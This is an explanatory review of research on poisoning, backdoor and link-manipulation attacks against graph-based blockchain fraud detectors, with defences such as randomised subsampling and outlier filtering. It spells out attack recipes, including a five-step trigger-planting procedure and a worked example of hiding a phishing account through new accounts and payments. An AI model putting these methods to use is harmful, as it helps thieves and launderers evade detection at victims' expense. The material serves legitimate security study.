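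Earlier tests also used equal numbers of training examples per class, although real classes are uneven, and kept default settings suited to clean data. Both choices made attacks look stronger. When Lingam and colleagues tried just 20 combinations of settings, as an operator might, the attack reported as the best did no better than random flips at poisoning rates of 5% and 15%. The earlier studies also did not report how much results varied between data splits or test models designed to withstand false labels. Poisoning the validation set made the attacks stronger again, but overall the corrections reduced the damage. On Cora-ML, they reduced the damage from the strongest earlier attack by an average of about nine percentage points.

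The team then built stronger attacks of its own. The most successful type replaces the GNN with a linear model that the attacker can solve exactly. It starts from S = Â²X, which blends the node features X over two links with the same matrix Â that a graph convolutional network uses. Fitting a linear model to the labels gives these scores for the unlabelled nodes:

scores = Sᵤ(SₗᵀSₗ + λI)⁻¹Sₗᵀ ỹ = Kỹ

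Sₗ and Sᵤ are the rows of S for labelled and unlabelled nodes, and I is the identity matrix. A superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and λ is a setting that keeps the model's weights small. The matrix K depends only on the links and features, so the attacker can calculate it once. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the weight of label j in the score of node i. If "illicit" is 1 and "licit" is 0, flipping label j from illicit to licit lowers node i's score by Kᵢⱼ.

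For the linear model, the two-level problem then reduces to sorting. The attacker adds up each flip's effect on the test nodes and takes the most harmful flips that the budget allows. Lingam and colleagues summed over all test nodes to lower overall accuracy. Summing over a few chosen accounts instead would protect them. The flips also worked on real GNNs, which the attack had not modelled exactly.

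The table shows a GNN's accuracy on a larger citation network with 169,343 papers, 90,941 of them in the training set. The 2019 attack comes from *A Unified Framework*.

| Labels flipped | Random flips | 2019 attack | Lingam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.1% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 3% | 67.1% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 48.2% |

Random label flips had almost no effect at rates between 1% and 5%, but at the highest rate, well-chosen flips lowered the model's score by 19 points more than random ones did. At 3%, the 2019 attack did more damage than the newer one. On Cora-ML, the newer attack and the strongest earlier one did about equal damage at 5%, but the gap between them reached eight points at 20%.

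Flipping a single training label can substantially lower a model's accuracy. Researchers reduced the Cora-ML citation network to 93 papers with 19 training labels and tried every possible single-label flip. The most damaging flip lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits of the data.

Lingam and colleagues proved that random label flips do the most harm when each class has only one wrong label to flip to, because the errors in that class then all carry the same label. This is always the case for a fraud detector that sorts accounts into licit and illicit, which favours the attacker.

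An attacker can also see the links on a public ledger. In the team's test on Cora-ML, flipping 10% of labels left accuracy at 69.5% when the attacker knew the links and 74.8% when the attacker had to guess them from the features. Hiding the true labels of the test nodes from the attacker made little difference.

These effects may be quite different in size on a blockchain. In Cora-ML, 82% of links join papers of the same class, but a phishing account has many links to its victims. The labels that most influence its score may therefore be harder to predict.

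### False labels in Ethereum data

Experiments on Ethereum data give a rough idea of how much damage false labels do, although the labels were not chosen to cause harm. *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning* (2025) tested models that predict whether a deposit address and a withdrawal address at Tornado Cash belong to the same user. These models are built for tracing rather than fraud detection, but they learn from similar features, and their labels are just as scarce, with 291 known pairs in the benchmark.

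The researchers added false pairs to the training set and measured F1 over ten splits. MixBroker, GraphSAGE and GIN are existing GNN-based models, and StealthLink is the paper's own.

| False pairs added | MixBroker | GraphSAGE | GIN | StealthLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.987 |
| 5% | 0.802 | 0.677 | 0.806 | 0.949 |
| 20% | 0.692 | 0.583 | 0.749 | 0.881 |
| 50% | 0.565 | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.763 |

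At 5%, which is about 15 pairs if the rate refers to the whole benchmark, GraphSAGE lost 16 points and GIN lost two. The type of model can evidently matter as much as the number of false labels, at least on such a small dataset. The data behind the "clean" row also contains some errors, because the original pairs came from rules of thumb that are sometimes wrong.

StealthLink held up best, which the paper attributes to general patterns the model learned from another task. The researchers first trained it on 54,504 labelled Bitcoin accounts and then froze that part of the model, so the false pairs could affect only the final classifier. The experiment kept the Bitcoin labels clean, and an attacker who could also corrupt them might do more damage.

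Anomaly detectors have no labels to flip, but many train on accounts that the operator assumes are legitimate. Fraud among those accounts acts like a false label. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested this on XBlock, a collection of Ethereum data, by mixing known fraud into the training accounts and into the data used to set the alert threshold.

With fraud at 5% of the pool, the detector's AUROC stayed at 0.99, meaning that it gave a random fraudulent account a more suspicious score than a random legitimate one about 99% of the time. But it caught only 68.2% of accounts using one type of camouflage, down from 80.5%. The false-positive rate also fell, from 4.6% to 3.4%, which suggests that the fraud in the pool had made the threshold more lenient.

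The effect was not consistent. When fraud made up its natural share of the pool, 0.8%, detection of the same camouflage rose to 85.6%. On Reddit data, detection was also higher with 5% fraud than with none. The researchers reached 5% by repeating existing fraud examples, whereas an attacker could add accounts that resemble the ones they want to hide.

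## Can a hidden trigger make a detector clear illicit transactions?

An attacker who flips labels makes the detector wrong about every account of some kind, and an operator who tests on such accounts may notice. A backdoor is more selective. The model learns to link a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen output, and behaves almost normally on anything without the trigger. A thief could add the trigger to an illicit transaction so that the detector clears it. Ordinary test data do not contain the trigger, so a detector with a backdoor can still score well on them.

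Zhang, Jia and colleagues tried a backdoor attack on Bitcoin data in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Their GNN labelled a transaction illicit or licit by classifying a whole graph, which contained that transaction and the transactions that had sent bitcoin to it or received bitcoin from it.

### Planting the trigger

The trigger is a small random graph, and the attack has five steps:

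1. The attacker chooses a number of nodes for the trigger and links each pair of them with a fixed probability. A random shape is meant to be rare in clean data, so that the GNN can tell it apart.
2. The attacker takes a small share of the training graphs. In each one, the attacker picks the same number of nodes at random and replaces the links among them with the trigger's links.
3. The attacker labels all of these graphs "licit".
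4. The operator trains the GNN as usual. The altered graphs have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the GNN learns to connect the two.
5. At the time of use, the attacker inserts the trigger into the graph of an illicit transaction.

The attacker does not need to know what type of GNN the operator uses, and the trigger can vary from graph to graph. In a test on a GNN trained to detect fake Twitter accounts, a fixed trigger worked in 82% of cases, and a new random trigger of the same size and density for every graph worked in 81%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that small random graphs are similar enough for the GNN to treat them as one pattern.

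### Results on Bitcoin

The Bitcoin data were 658 labelled transactions from the Elliptic dataset, half illicit and half licit. The team trained on 438 of them and tested on 220. They poisoned 5% of the training graphs, or about 22. The trigger had three nodes, and the graphs had an average of 11.5.

Accuracy on clean test graphs fell from 73% to 70%. When the team added the trigger to the 110 illicit test graphs, the GNN labelled 78% of them licit. However, a clean GNN had already mislabelled 40% of these graphs without any trigger. The team also measured what happened with the trigger in only the training graphs or only the test graphs:

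| Trigger in training graphs | Trigger in test graphs | Illicit graphs labelled licit | Approximate number out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 44 |
| Yes | No | 45% | 50 |
| No | Yes | 51% | 56 |
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 86 |

Adding the trigger only at test time, which is evasion, let about 12 more illicit transactions through. Poisoning the training data as well let through another 30. The backdoor itself accounts for about 30 of the 86 errors, far fewer than the headline rate of 78% suggests. That effect is still large, and too large to be chance even with only 110 test graphs. The five-point rise when the trigger was only in the training graphs could be chance.

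### How realistic was the test?

The detector was weak to begin with. It missed 40% of illicit graphs, and its 73% accuracy on balanced data implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of licit ones. On a ledger where one transaction in a thousand is illicit, fewer than one in 200 of its alerts would be correct, so few operators would deploy it.

One likely reason is that the GNN's only feature for each transaction was the number of links, although Elliptic supplies 166 features. A detector that also used amounts and timing would have evidence that this trigger does not alter, which might make the attack harder. But more features would also give an attacker more places to hide a trigger.

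The attack also requires false labels, but only for the poisoned examples that are illicit. The team chose the 22 training graphs at random from balanced data, so about half were already licit and about 11 labels had to change. In Elliptic's usual training period, where 11.6% of the labelled transactions are illicit, a 5% poisoning rate would mean altering about 1,495 transactions and falsifying about 170 labels. The experiment does not show whether a backdoor would work as well with this smaller share of illicit transactions.

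The changes to the links in Step 2 are the least realistic part, because nobody can remove or create links between transactions that are already on the ledger. A real attacker would have to build the trigger from new transactions while moving the money. This seems feasible for a pattern of three transactions, but the attacker would also need dozens or hundreds of such patterns in the training data, many with false labels.

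### Voting on random samples

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence called randomised subsampling. To classify a test graph, the operator keeps a random 10% of all possible node pairs, linked or not, treats the other pairs as unlinked, and runs the GNN on the result. The operator repeats this 100 times and takes the majority label. A small trigger will be missing from most samples, so it can change only a minority of the votes.

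This reasoning leads to a guarantee. Suppose a graph has s pairs, each sample keeps z of them, and the trigger changes R of them. The probability that a sample misses every changed pair is

q = C(s − R, z) / C(s, z),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A sample that misses every changed pair gets the same label as before. If the winning label had a share p of the votes without the trigger, the trigger can therefore lower that share by at most 1 − q. The label keeps its majority as long as

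p − (1 − q) > 0.5, or equivalently q > 1.5 − p.

A graph of 12 nodes, about the average for the Bitcoin data, has 66 node pairs, and each sample keeps seven. A three-node trigger changes at most three pairs, and 71% of samples contain none of them. The guarantee then holds if more than 79% of the samples had the same label before the trigger was added. A four-node trigger can change six pairs, and slightly more than half of the samples contain at least one of them, so there is no guarantee even if the original vote was unanimous.

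The guarantee covers only changes made at the time of use. It ensures that adding the trigger will not change the label, but the label may already be wrong. If the poisoned GNN clears an illicit transaction without the trigger, the vote will probably clear it too.

On all three datasets in the study, the defence lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean graphs. The paper plots the Bitcoin results as curves and gives figures in its text only for Twitter. On Twitter, voting lowered the success rate of a 13-node trigger by 39 percentage points and reduced accuracy by only two points. Against a 19-node trigger, it lowered the success rate by less than one point. The guarantee on Twitter covered triggers of at most about six nodes, so even the larger reduction, against the 13-node trigger, was not guaranteed.

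Keeping more pairs in each sample made the GNN more accurate but also preserved more of the trigger. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for a different attack. Subsampling during training significantly reduced accuracy, and the backdoor still worked because its trigger changed very few links.

Another possible defence is to search for unusually dense groups of nodes. This could catch a trigger whose nodes are all linked to each other. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond with a sparser trigger, and their own trigger still worked when it was sparser than the average clean graph.

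### Triggers fitted to each graph

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained a second neural network to design a different trigger for every graph. This lets the attacker use knowledge of the graph, which a random trigger in a random place does not. Their datasets included a Bitcoin network with 5,664 nodes. Across their main tests, the attack succeeded more than 91.4% of the time when the GNN classified whole graphs and more than 69.1% of the time when it classified single nodes. Accuracy on clean data fell by less than 2.4 percentage points.

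This attack threatens operators who download models, rather than those who train on public data. In this study, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained GNN and publishes it, and the operator then adapts it to a new task, so the attacker does not have to poison the operator's own training set.

In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned training data and included Bitcoin transaction graphs in their tests. Their method scores each node's importance from its links and features, then places the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes. Forty parties trained the GNN together, and a fifth of them were malicious. Each malicious party poisoned half of its graphs, so about 10% of all training graphs were poisoned.

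With a four-node trigger, the GNN assigned the attacker's label to 99% of the Bitcoin test graphs, compared with 57% and 63% for two versions with random triggers. Accuracy on clean graphs was 72%, down from 73% without an attack. These success rates can't be compared with the 78% above because Yang and colleagues counted all test graphs, including those that already had the attacker's label. If their data had the same mix of labels as the earlier Bitcoin set, a clean GNN with the same error rates would have assigned that label to about 63% of the graphs anyway. The random triggers may therefore have had almost no effect, but the attack that reached 99% clearly succeeded.

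Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After 200 more rounds without any poisoned graphs, the four-node trigger still worked on 95% of the Bitcoin graphs. An operator who updates an existing model with clean data instead of training a new one could leave the backdoor in place for a long time.

The attack was easier to see on the Bitcoin dataset than on the other five. The altered Bitcoin graphs scored 0.55 and 0.65 against their originals on two measures of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. On the other datasets, every score for a trigger of this size was at least 0.88. Bitcoin graphs are small, so four rewired nodes make up a large part of them.

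Yang and colleagues also developed a stronger form of voting. It uses a fixed rule to divide the test graph into parts that share no nodes or links, then takes a vote among them. A trigger of limited size can affect only a limited number of parts, so the guarantee does not depend on random samples. This defence stopped all the attack's triggers on all six datasets. The accuracy it could guarantee against any trigger of size 20 was close to normal accuracy in some cases and moderately lower in others.

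Strong triggers can also stand out in the training data. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2024) poisoned PubMed, a network of medical papers linked by citations, then trained an outlier detector on it and removed the 3% of nodes that looked most unusual. This cut the success rate of the attack by Xi and colleagues from 86.6% to zero, and that of a newer attack from 92.3% to zero, while accuracy hardly changed. Random triggers looked normal enough to survive, but they worked only about 30% of the time even without the filter. The team then built an attack that trains its trigger generator against an outlier detector to make the triggers resemble ordinary nodes. It got past the defences they tried and kept a high success rate. An outlier filter is therefore useful against existing triggers but may fail against an attacker who expects it.

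### Backdoors with honest labels

Three newer lines of work relax some of the assumptions behind the Bitcoin experiment, but none used blockchain data. In clean-label poisoning, every inserted example carries the label that an honest annotator would give it. Against a fraud detector, the attacker would add the trigger to legitimate transactions in the training data, and to illicit ones only after training.

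*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents its attack as the first clean-label backdoor on GNNs that classify single nodes, although the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) lists one from 2023. Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder because the GNN can already classify the poisoned nodes from their normal features, so it can fit the labels without learning the trigger.

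The attack gets around this by choosing nodes that are hard to classify. To find them, it trains a substitute GNN on the same data and selects nodes in the target class that the substitute classifies with low confidence. It prefers nodes with few links, since altering those disturbs fewer neighbours. It then overwrites the 5% of their features that most affect the substitute's predictions. A small neural network generates the new values and is trained to maximise the substitute's confidence in the target class. Two further terms in its training loss keep the altered nodes similar to their neighbours and to their original state.

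The tests used three citation networks and four types of GNN. With 1% or 2% of the training nodes altered, the attack succeeded between 93.9% and 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean nodes never fell by more than half a percentage point. Random triggers on random nodes, also with correct labels, succeeded only 41% to 83% of the time, so the careful selection made a large difference. Removing links between dissimilar nodes, a common defence, left the success rate above 95%.

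If this attack worked on a ledger, an attacker would no longer need to deceive Etherscan's contributors or any other labeller. The first of two obstacles is that an account's features depend on one another, so the attacker could not set every feature freely. For example, an account's total received can't be smaller than its largest incoming payment. In a citation network, the features describe the words in a paper, and the attack can change each one separately.

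The other obstacle is that most Elliptic transactions have no label, and an attacker's own harmless transfers would probably have none either. These unlabelled transfers could still affect a GNN as neighbours of labelled transactions, but Xia and colleagues did not test this.

### A trigger made of one link

Many ledgers contain more than one kind of node. An Ethereum graph, for instance, can include both users and smart contracts, which makes it heterogeneous. GNNs for such graphs follow paths like user–contract–user, which connects two users who have called the same contract.

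*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a path as the trigger. The attacker chooses one node with few connections as the trigger node, gives each poisoned training node one new link connecting it to the trigger node along the chosen path, and changes the poisoned nodes' labels. After training, the model gives the attacker's label to any node with the same connection.

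In the paper's cryptocurrency example, a thief's account calls the same smart contract as the trigger account, and the detector classifies the thief's account as legitimate. In a variant, the attacker connects a copy of the trigger account to a stranger's account so that the detector marks the stranger's account as fraudulent, which could get it frozen.

The experiments used networks of research papers, authors and films. An attacker whose additions were limited to 1% of the training set's nodes and links could get their own node misclassified in 87% of cases on one dataset, 93% on another and 83% on the film data, averaged over six GNNs. The new attack was more consistent than five older attacks under the same limit, which succeeded in 6% to 89% of cases, but two of those did better on the film data.

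Earlier tests measured success on single nodes by attaching triggers to many test nodes at once, so triggers on nearby nodes could strengthen or weaken one another. Chen, Li and colleagues corrected this by adding one trigger at a time, which is closer to what a thief with a few accounts to protect would do.

This type of trigger suits a ledger better than the random subgraph does because it only adds links. However, the attack still needs false labels, and the attacker would not control who else calls the contract. If the contract became popular, many ordinary accounts would carry the trigger, and if the trigger were tied to the label "fraudulent", the operator would soon see many false alarms.

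Defences had mixed results. On the film data, removing links between dissimilar nodes cut the success rate of the attack variant aimed at other people's nodes from 89% to 44%, but also lowered F1 by five points. On one of the bibliographic datasets, the same defence did not reduce the attack's success rate.

### Triggers in a sequence of payments

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in models that process a bank client's card payments in order, with each payment represented only by a code for the type of merchant. The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups the client belonged to, or whether the client was married, so the study did not test fraud detection.

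The basic attack adds one or two rare merchant codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reverses the labels of those sequences. Adding the same codes to a new sequence should then produce the wrong answer. One to three codes were enough in most cases, but results depended heavily on the data and the type of model. Some backdoors did not work at all. Common codes also worked as triggers, though the attacker needed four or five of them. On one dataset, a recurrent network responded to the trigger only at the end of the sequence, so a few later payments might have disabled the trigger.

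A stealthier version requires access to the model itself. It changes only the internal numbers that represent two rare codes, so predictions for clients who never use those codes stay the same. The altered model got 82% to 86% of sequences with the trigger wrong on the marital-status data, but only 41% to 67% on the data about clients leaving. The clean models were only 55% to 64% accurate, so they would have made many of these errors without a backdoor.

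A supervised detector that reads the execution traces of smart contracts could have a similar weakness, because anyone can publish a contract containing a function with an unusual name and call that function. This attack would not work on BlockGPT, which trains without labels and so cannot learn to connect a rare name with the label "licit".

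## Can added or deleted links hide an account from a graph-based detector?

An attacker can change which accounts are linked so that a suspicious account's surroundings look ordinary. This requires neither a trigger nor false labels. Researchers have tried it against anomaly detectors and GNNs, but many tests let the attacker delete links as well as add them, and deletion is impossible on a blockchain.

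### How OddBall scores an account

OddBall, which Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos published in 2010, is an anomaly detector that looks only at links. For each node i, it counts the neighbours, Nᵢ, and the links in the neighbourhood, Eᵢ. The second number includes both the node's own links and any links among its neighbours. In many networks, E grows roughly as a power of N, so OddBall fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the nodes' counts:

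ln Eᵢ ≈ β₀ + β₁ ln Nᵢ

The line predicts Êᵢ = exp(β₀) · Nᵢ^β₁ links for a node with Nᵢ neighbours. The anomaly score measures how far the real count is from this prediction:

Sᵢ = [max(Eᵢ, Êᵢ) / min(Eᵢ, Êᵢ)] · ln(|Eᵢ − Êᵢ| + 1)

A node on the line scores zero. Nodes with far too few links are near-stars, whose neighbours are mostly not linked to each other, while nodes with far too many are near-cliques, whose neighbours are almost all linked to each other. A phishing account with many unrelated victims would probably look like a star.

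Suppose the fitted line is Ê = N^1.25. For an account with 16 neighbours, the line predicts 32 links in its neighbourhood. If none of the neighbours are linked to each other, the neighbourhood has 16 links, and the account's score is (32/16) · ln 17, or about 5.7. An account with eight neighbours who are all linked to each other has 36 links where the line predicts 13.5, and scores about 8.5.

### Why changing a link is poisoning

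If an attacker adds 12 links among the star's neighbours, the star's link count rises to 28 and its score falls to about 1.8. But each new link also changes the counts of the two neighbours it joins, and because OddBall fits the line to every node's counts, the line moves too.

An attacker could also lower the score without changing the star's neighbourhood. If the attacker added enough new stars elsewhere in the graph to reduce the predicted number of links for 16 neighbours from 32 to 20, the original star's score would fall to about 2.0.

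OddBall fits its line to the same graph it scores, so anyone who changes the graph also changes the training data. *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021), the main study of attacks on OddBall, therefore treats such changes as poisoning rather than evasion, in which the line would stay fixed.

### How BinarizedAttack chooses links

The attacker wants to lower the total score of some target accounts by changing as few links as possible. As with label flipping, this is a two-level problem, because the line must be refitted after every change to the graph. But a formula gives the fitted line exactly, so Zhu and colleagues could substitute it into the attacker's objective and solve a single problem.

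That problem is still hard because a link either exists or does not. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible links, far too many for the attacker to try every combination. Gradient methods normally handle large searches by calculating how the objective responds to a tiny change in each number, then adjusting all the numbers slightly. The attacker can't apply them directly to links, which can only be added or removed whole.

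One workaround is a greedy search that changes the link with the largest gradient, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until the budget runs out. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of adding or deleting a whole link. A budget of ten links also allows only ten steps. Another workaround lets links take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds the largest changes at the end, but the rounded graph may work much less well than the fractional one.

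BinarizedAttack gives each pair of nodes two variables. A continuous one, between 0 and 1, records how strongly the search favours changing that pair. A discrete one says whether to change it, and switches to "yes" when the continuous one reaches 0.5. Each round has three steps:

1. The program applies all the "yes" choices, adding a link where there was none and deleting it where there was one.
2. It refits the line to the altered graph and measures how far the targets are from it. This step uses only whole links, so it measures the effect of changes an attacker could make.
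3. It calculates the gradient and slightly adjusts the continuous variables. A penalty on their total pushes them towards zero, which limits the number of changes.

A continuous variable can rise over many rounds before it crosses 0.5, and it can fall back later. The search can therefore undo an early mistake, which the greedy method cannot do. The program repeats the search with different penalties and keeps the best result for each budget.

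### Results on OddBall

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on five graphs of about 1,000 nodes each. Two were random graphs, and the other three were samples from a blog network, Wikipedia votes and Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of Bitcoin traders. The Bitcoin-Alpha sample had 1,025 nodes and 2,311 links. The team chose 10 or 30 targets at random from the 50 highest-scoring nodes and averaged the results over five such choices.

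The attack lowered the targets' total score by up to about 90%. It changed less than 2% of the links for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30. On Bitcoin-Alpha, this was about four links per target. The greedy method did nearly as well when few link changes were allowed, but fell more than 10% behind when many were allowed.

These figures do not show how many targets would have escaped an alert, because the study measured the targets' total score and set no threshold. The total could also fall sharply even if one target's score barely changed.

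The team also tried two regression methods that give outliers less influence on the line, but both weakened the attack only slightly. This suggests that the attack worked mainly by changing the targets' own neighbourhoods, and that shifting the line contributed little. In that case, the attack would probably also work as evasion.

The changes left some trace in the link counts. With 30 targets on Bitcoin-Alpha, a statistical test comparing the link counts of all neighbourhoods before and after the attack gave p-values of 0.03 or 0.04 in five trials. The paper finds no significant shift because it uses a cutoff of 0.01, but every trial would have shown one at the more common cutoff of 0.05.

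### Detectors the attacker cannot see

An attacker may not know which detector an operator uses. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested graphs altered to fool OddBall on two other detectors, GAL (a GNN) and ReFeX (which summarises each node's neighbourhood in several rounds).

On Bitcoin-Alpha, changing 2% of the links lowered the sum of GAL's anomaly probabilities for the targets by 26%. For ReFeX, changing 50 links lowered the sum by 33%. Reductions of this size may not be enough to hide an account, since a target with a 90% anomaly probability under GAL would still have one of about 67% after a 26% reduction.

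The test also favoured the attacker. Bitcoin-Alpha came without anomaly labels, so the team labelled nodes with high OddBall scores as anomalous and trained both detectors on those labels. The detectors were in effect trained to reproduce OddBall's results, so the attack might transfer less well to a detector trained on real fraud cases.

A follow-up, *From Bi-Level to One-Level* by Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), extended the method to supervised GNN detectors. No formula gives a trained GNN's weights, so the attack uses a linear model as a substitute, much as Lingam and colleagues did for label flipping. The linear model gives extra weight to the rare anomalous class. The attack aims to lower the detector's overall accuracy, whereas the earlier method aimed to hide chosen accounts.

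The team tested the altered graphs on six GNN detectors that the attack had not used. The graphs were altered versions of two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. The researchers had created 150 anomalies in each network by linking random papers into cliques. The table shows AUC (the same measure as AUROC), which is 1 for a detector that ranks every anomaly above every normal node and 0.5 for one that ranks nodes at random.

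| Detector | Cora, clean | Cora, 2–5% of links changed | Cora, 20–25% | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 2–5% | Citeseer, 20–25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-reweight | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GAT-reweight | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| FdGars | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GEM | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Player2vec | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
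| GraphSMOTE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The attack transferred, but it needed many changes to do serious damage. When it changed 2–5% of the links, no detector lost more than nine points. At 20–25%, detectors lost between 9 and 23 points, and some were close to guessing. Changing a fifth of the links in the Elliptic dataset would mean changing about 47,000.

### What a ledger allows

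The links in Bitcoin-Alpha are trust ratings that traders gave each other, though people often mistake the dataset for payment data because of its name. Zhu and colleagues kept only the positive ratings, and none of their experiments used a payment ledger.

In one attack scenario, the operator asks whether two nodes are linked, and the attacker falsifies the answer. A blockchain operator can read the links from its own copy of the ledger, so an attacker has to make real transactions to change them. *TSGN* (2021), a study of phishing detection on Ethereum, builds its networks from these permanent records. The attacker can't delete links, and can't create a payment between two strangers because sending one requires the sender's key. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) raises the same doubt about graph attacks in general, since real attackers may not be free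 to change any link they like.

The BinarizedAttack papers give limited evidence on how well the attack would work with additions alone. In the Wikipedia network, added links lowered one target's score from 6.05 to 0.69. Deletions lowered another target's score from 8.4 to 0.29, and a mixture lowered a third from 5.34 to 0.42. Additions can therefore be enough, but this example covers only one account. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 94.7% of the changes were to links that directly involved a target. An attacker who owned the target account could make the additions among these changes, but the papers do not report how many there were.

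Under OddBall's formula, adding links can hide both of its suspicious patterns, at least if the fitted line stays roughly where it was. To hide the earlier star with 16 neighbours, the attacker creates eight new accounts and links them to the star and to each other. This takes 36 payments and costs about a dollar at typical Ethereum fees in 2026. The star now has 24 neighbours and 52 links, close to the 53.1 links the line predicts, so its score falls from 5.7 to 0.8. The account in the clique can reach the same counts, and so the same score, by paying 16 unrelated accounts.

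Disguising the star this way puts each of the eight new accounts in a clique, with a score of about 8.5, so OddBall would raise alerts one link away from the account the attacker wanted to hide. The attacker could spread the new links more thinly, but would probably need more accounts.

Results that rely on deletions are still somewhat relevant because a thief who plans ahead can avoid making a revealing payment. Old links also disappear from a detector's graph if it uses only the last few weeks of transactions.

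Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) studied a form of this planning in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. Their attack keeps the sender of each transaction but changes the recipient, which a launderer could do before sending the money. This is evasion, because the detector is already trained and stays fixed. The attacker knows the model completely. The attack also tries to preserve the number of loops of two or three payments, since a change might reveal it. On synthetic and realistic money-laundering data, the attack reduced detection much more than simpler changes did. Training the detector on attacked graphs made it more robust.

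Their detectors treat every payment as a separate link. OddBall, as Zhu and colleagues used it, counts repeated payments between two accounts as one link, so paying the same account again would not change its score. This difference matters because pairs of accounts with repeated transactions accounted for more than 91% of all transactions in the money-laundering data.

### Fraud gangs that add accounts

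Graph injection attacks suit a ledger much better because they only add new nodes and their links. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated a gang that creates extra accounts to make its existing fraudulent ones look legitimate. Every added link involves at least one new account, so the gang never has to link two accounts that belong to other people. The attack happens after training, so it is evasion rather than poisoning.

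The attack, MonTi, uses a transformer to generate the features and links of all the new nodes at once. It learns from a substitute GNN, so the gang does not need to know the real detector. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that three specialised fraud detectors classified as legitimate, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Medical insurance |
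|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

The attack was much weaker on the insurance data, the only financial data in the study. The results also depended on the detector. On spam reviews, PC-GNN missed almost everything after the attack, while GAGA's performance hardly changed.

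The attack worked better for larger gangs. In the fake-news data, CARE-GNN's error rate rose from 48% to 59% for gangs that had at most ten members and direct neighbours in total, and from 55% to 99% for those with more than 1,000. The test's rules generally let larger gangs add more nodes, which may explain part of the difference.

MonTi sets the new nodes' features directly. As with the clean-label backdoor, the gang would have less freedom on a ledger, because it would have to find payments that produce both the right features and the right links.

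### Poisoning time-stamped graphs

Ledgers also record when each payment happened, and temporal GNNs learn from these time-stamped links. Some of these models keep a memory for each node and update it after every interaction, so false links can corrupt that memory.

In *Spear and Shield*, Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) introduced T-SPEAR, a poisoning attack that only adds links. The attacker trains a substitute model to predict who will interact next, then adds links to which the model assigns the lowest probability. To make the false links less noticeable, the attacker matches their times to the usual distribution, connects only recently active nodes, and limits how many false links each node receives.

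One of the four datasets was Bitcoin-OTC, another network of trust ratings between traders. For each interaction, the models had to pick the true partner from a list that also held 100 false candidates. A model scores 100 if it always ranks the true partner first and 50 if it always ranks them second. When T-SPEAR added three false links for every ten real ones, the scores of four models fell by 3 to 6 points. Random links lowered them by 0.3 to 5.7 points, so choosing the links carefully added less than three points to the drop for any model.

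The attack did more damage on Wikipedia data, where one model's score fell from 80.5 to 60.0. T-SHIELD, a defence from the same paper, brought the score back to 76.1, mainly by leaving out links that the model rates as unlikely. In a fraud detector, such a filter might also remove the unusual payments that the detector is supposed to learn from.

T-SPEAR only adds links, but it would still be hard to carry out on a ledger because many of those links join other people's accounts. Lee and colleagues also added false links to the validation and test data, so poisoned training may not explain all of the damage.

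*LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) changes only the training data. The attack removes the most influential links and replaces them with false ones, and it lowered performance by an average of 29.47% on four datasets. None of the datasets was financial, and the attack depends on deletions, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could do to a blockchain detector. The models in both studies only predicted future links, so neither study tested fraud detection. A more recent paper on changing graphs, *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026), attacks privacy-protected statistics instead of detectors.

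### Removing addresses from Bitcoin data

*Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* searched Elliptic++, the version of the Elliptic dataset with labelled addresses, for paths along which bitcoin could move from an illicit address to a licit one through one to three unlabelled addresses. It then removed the unlabelled addresses that a detector scored as most suspicious. For paths with one unlabelled address, removing it left no other path of the same kind between the two ends in 98.3% of 5,331 cases. For paths with three, removing only the most suspicious one had the same effect in 90.1% of 57,509 cases.

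The study tested the laundering routes but did not rerun the detector on the altered graph, so the results do not show whether missing links would make it less accurate. The study also added no new links, although a launderer who lost one address could create another.

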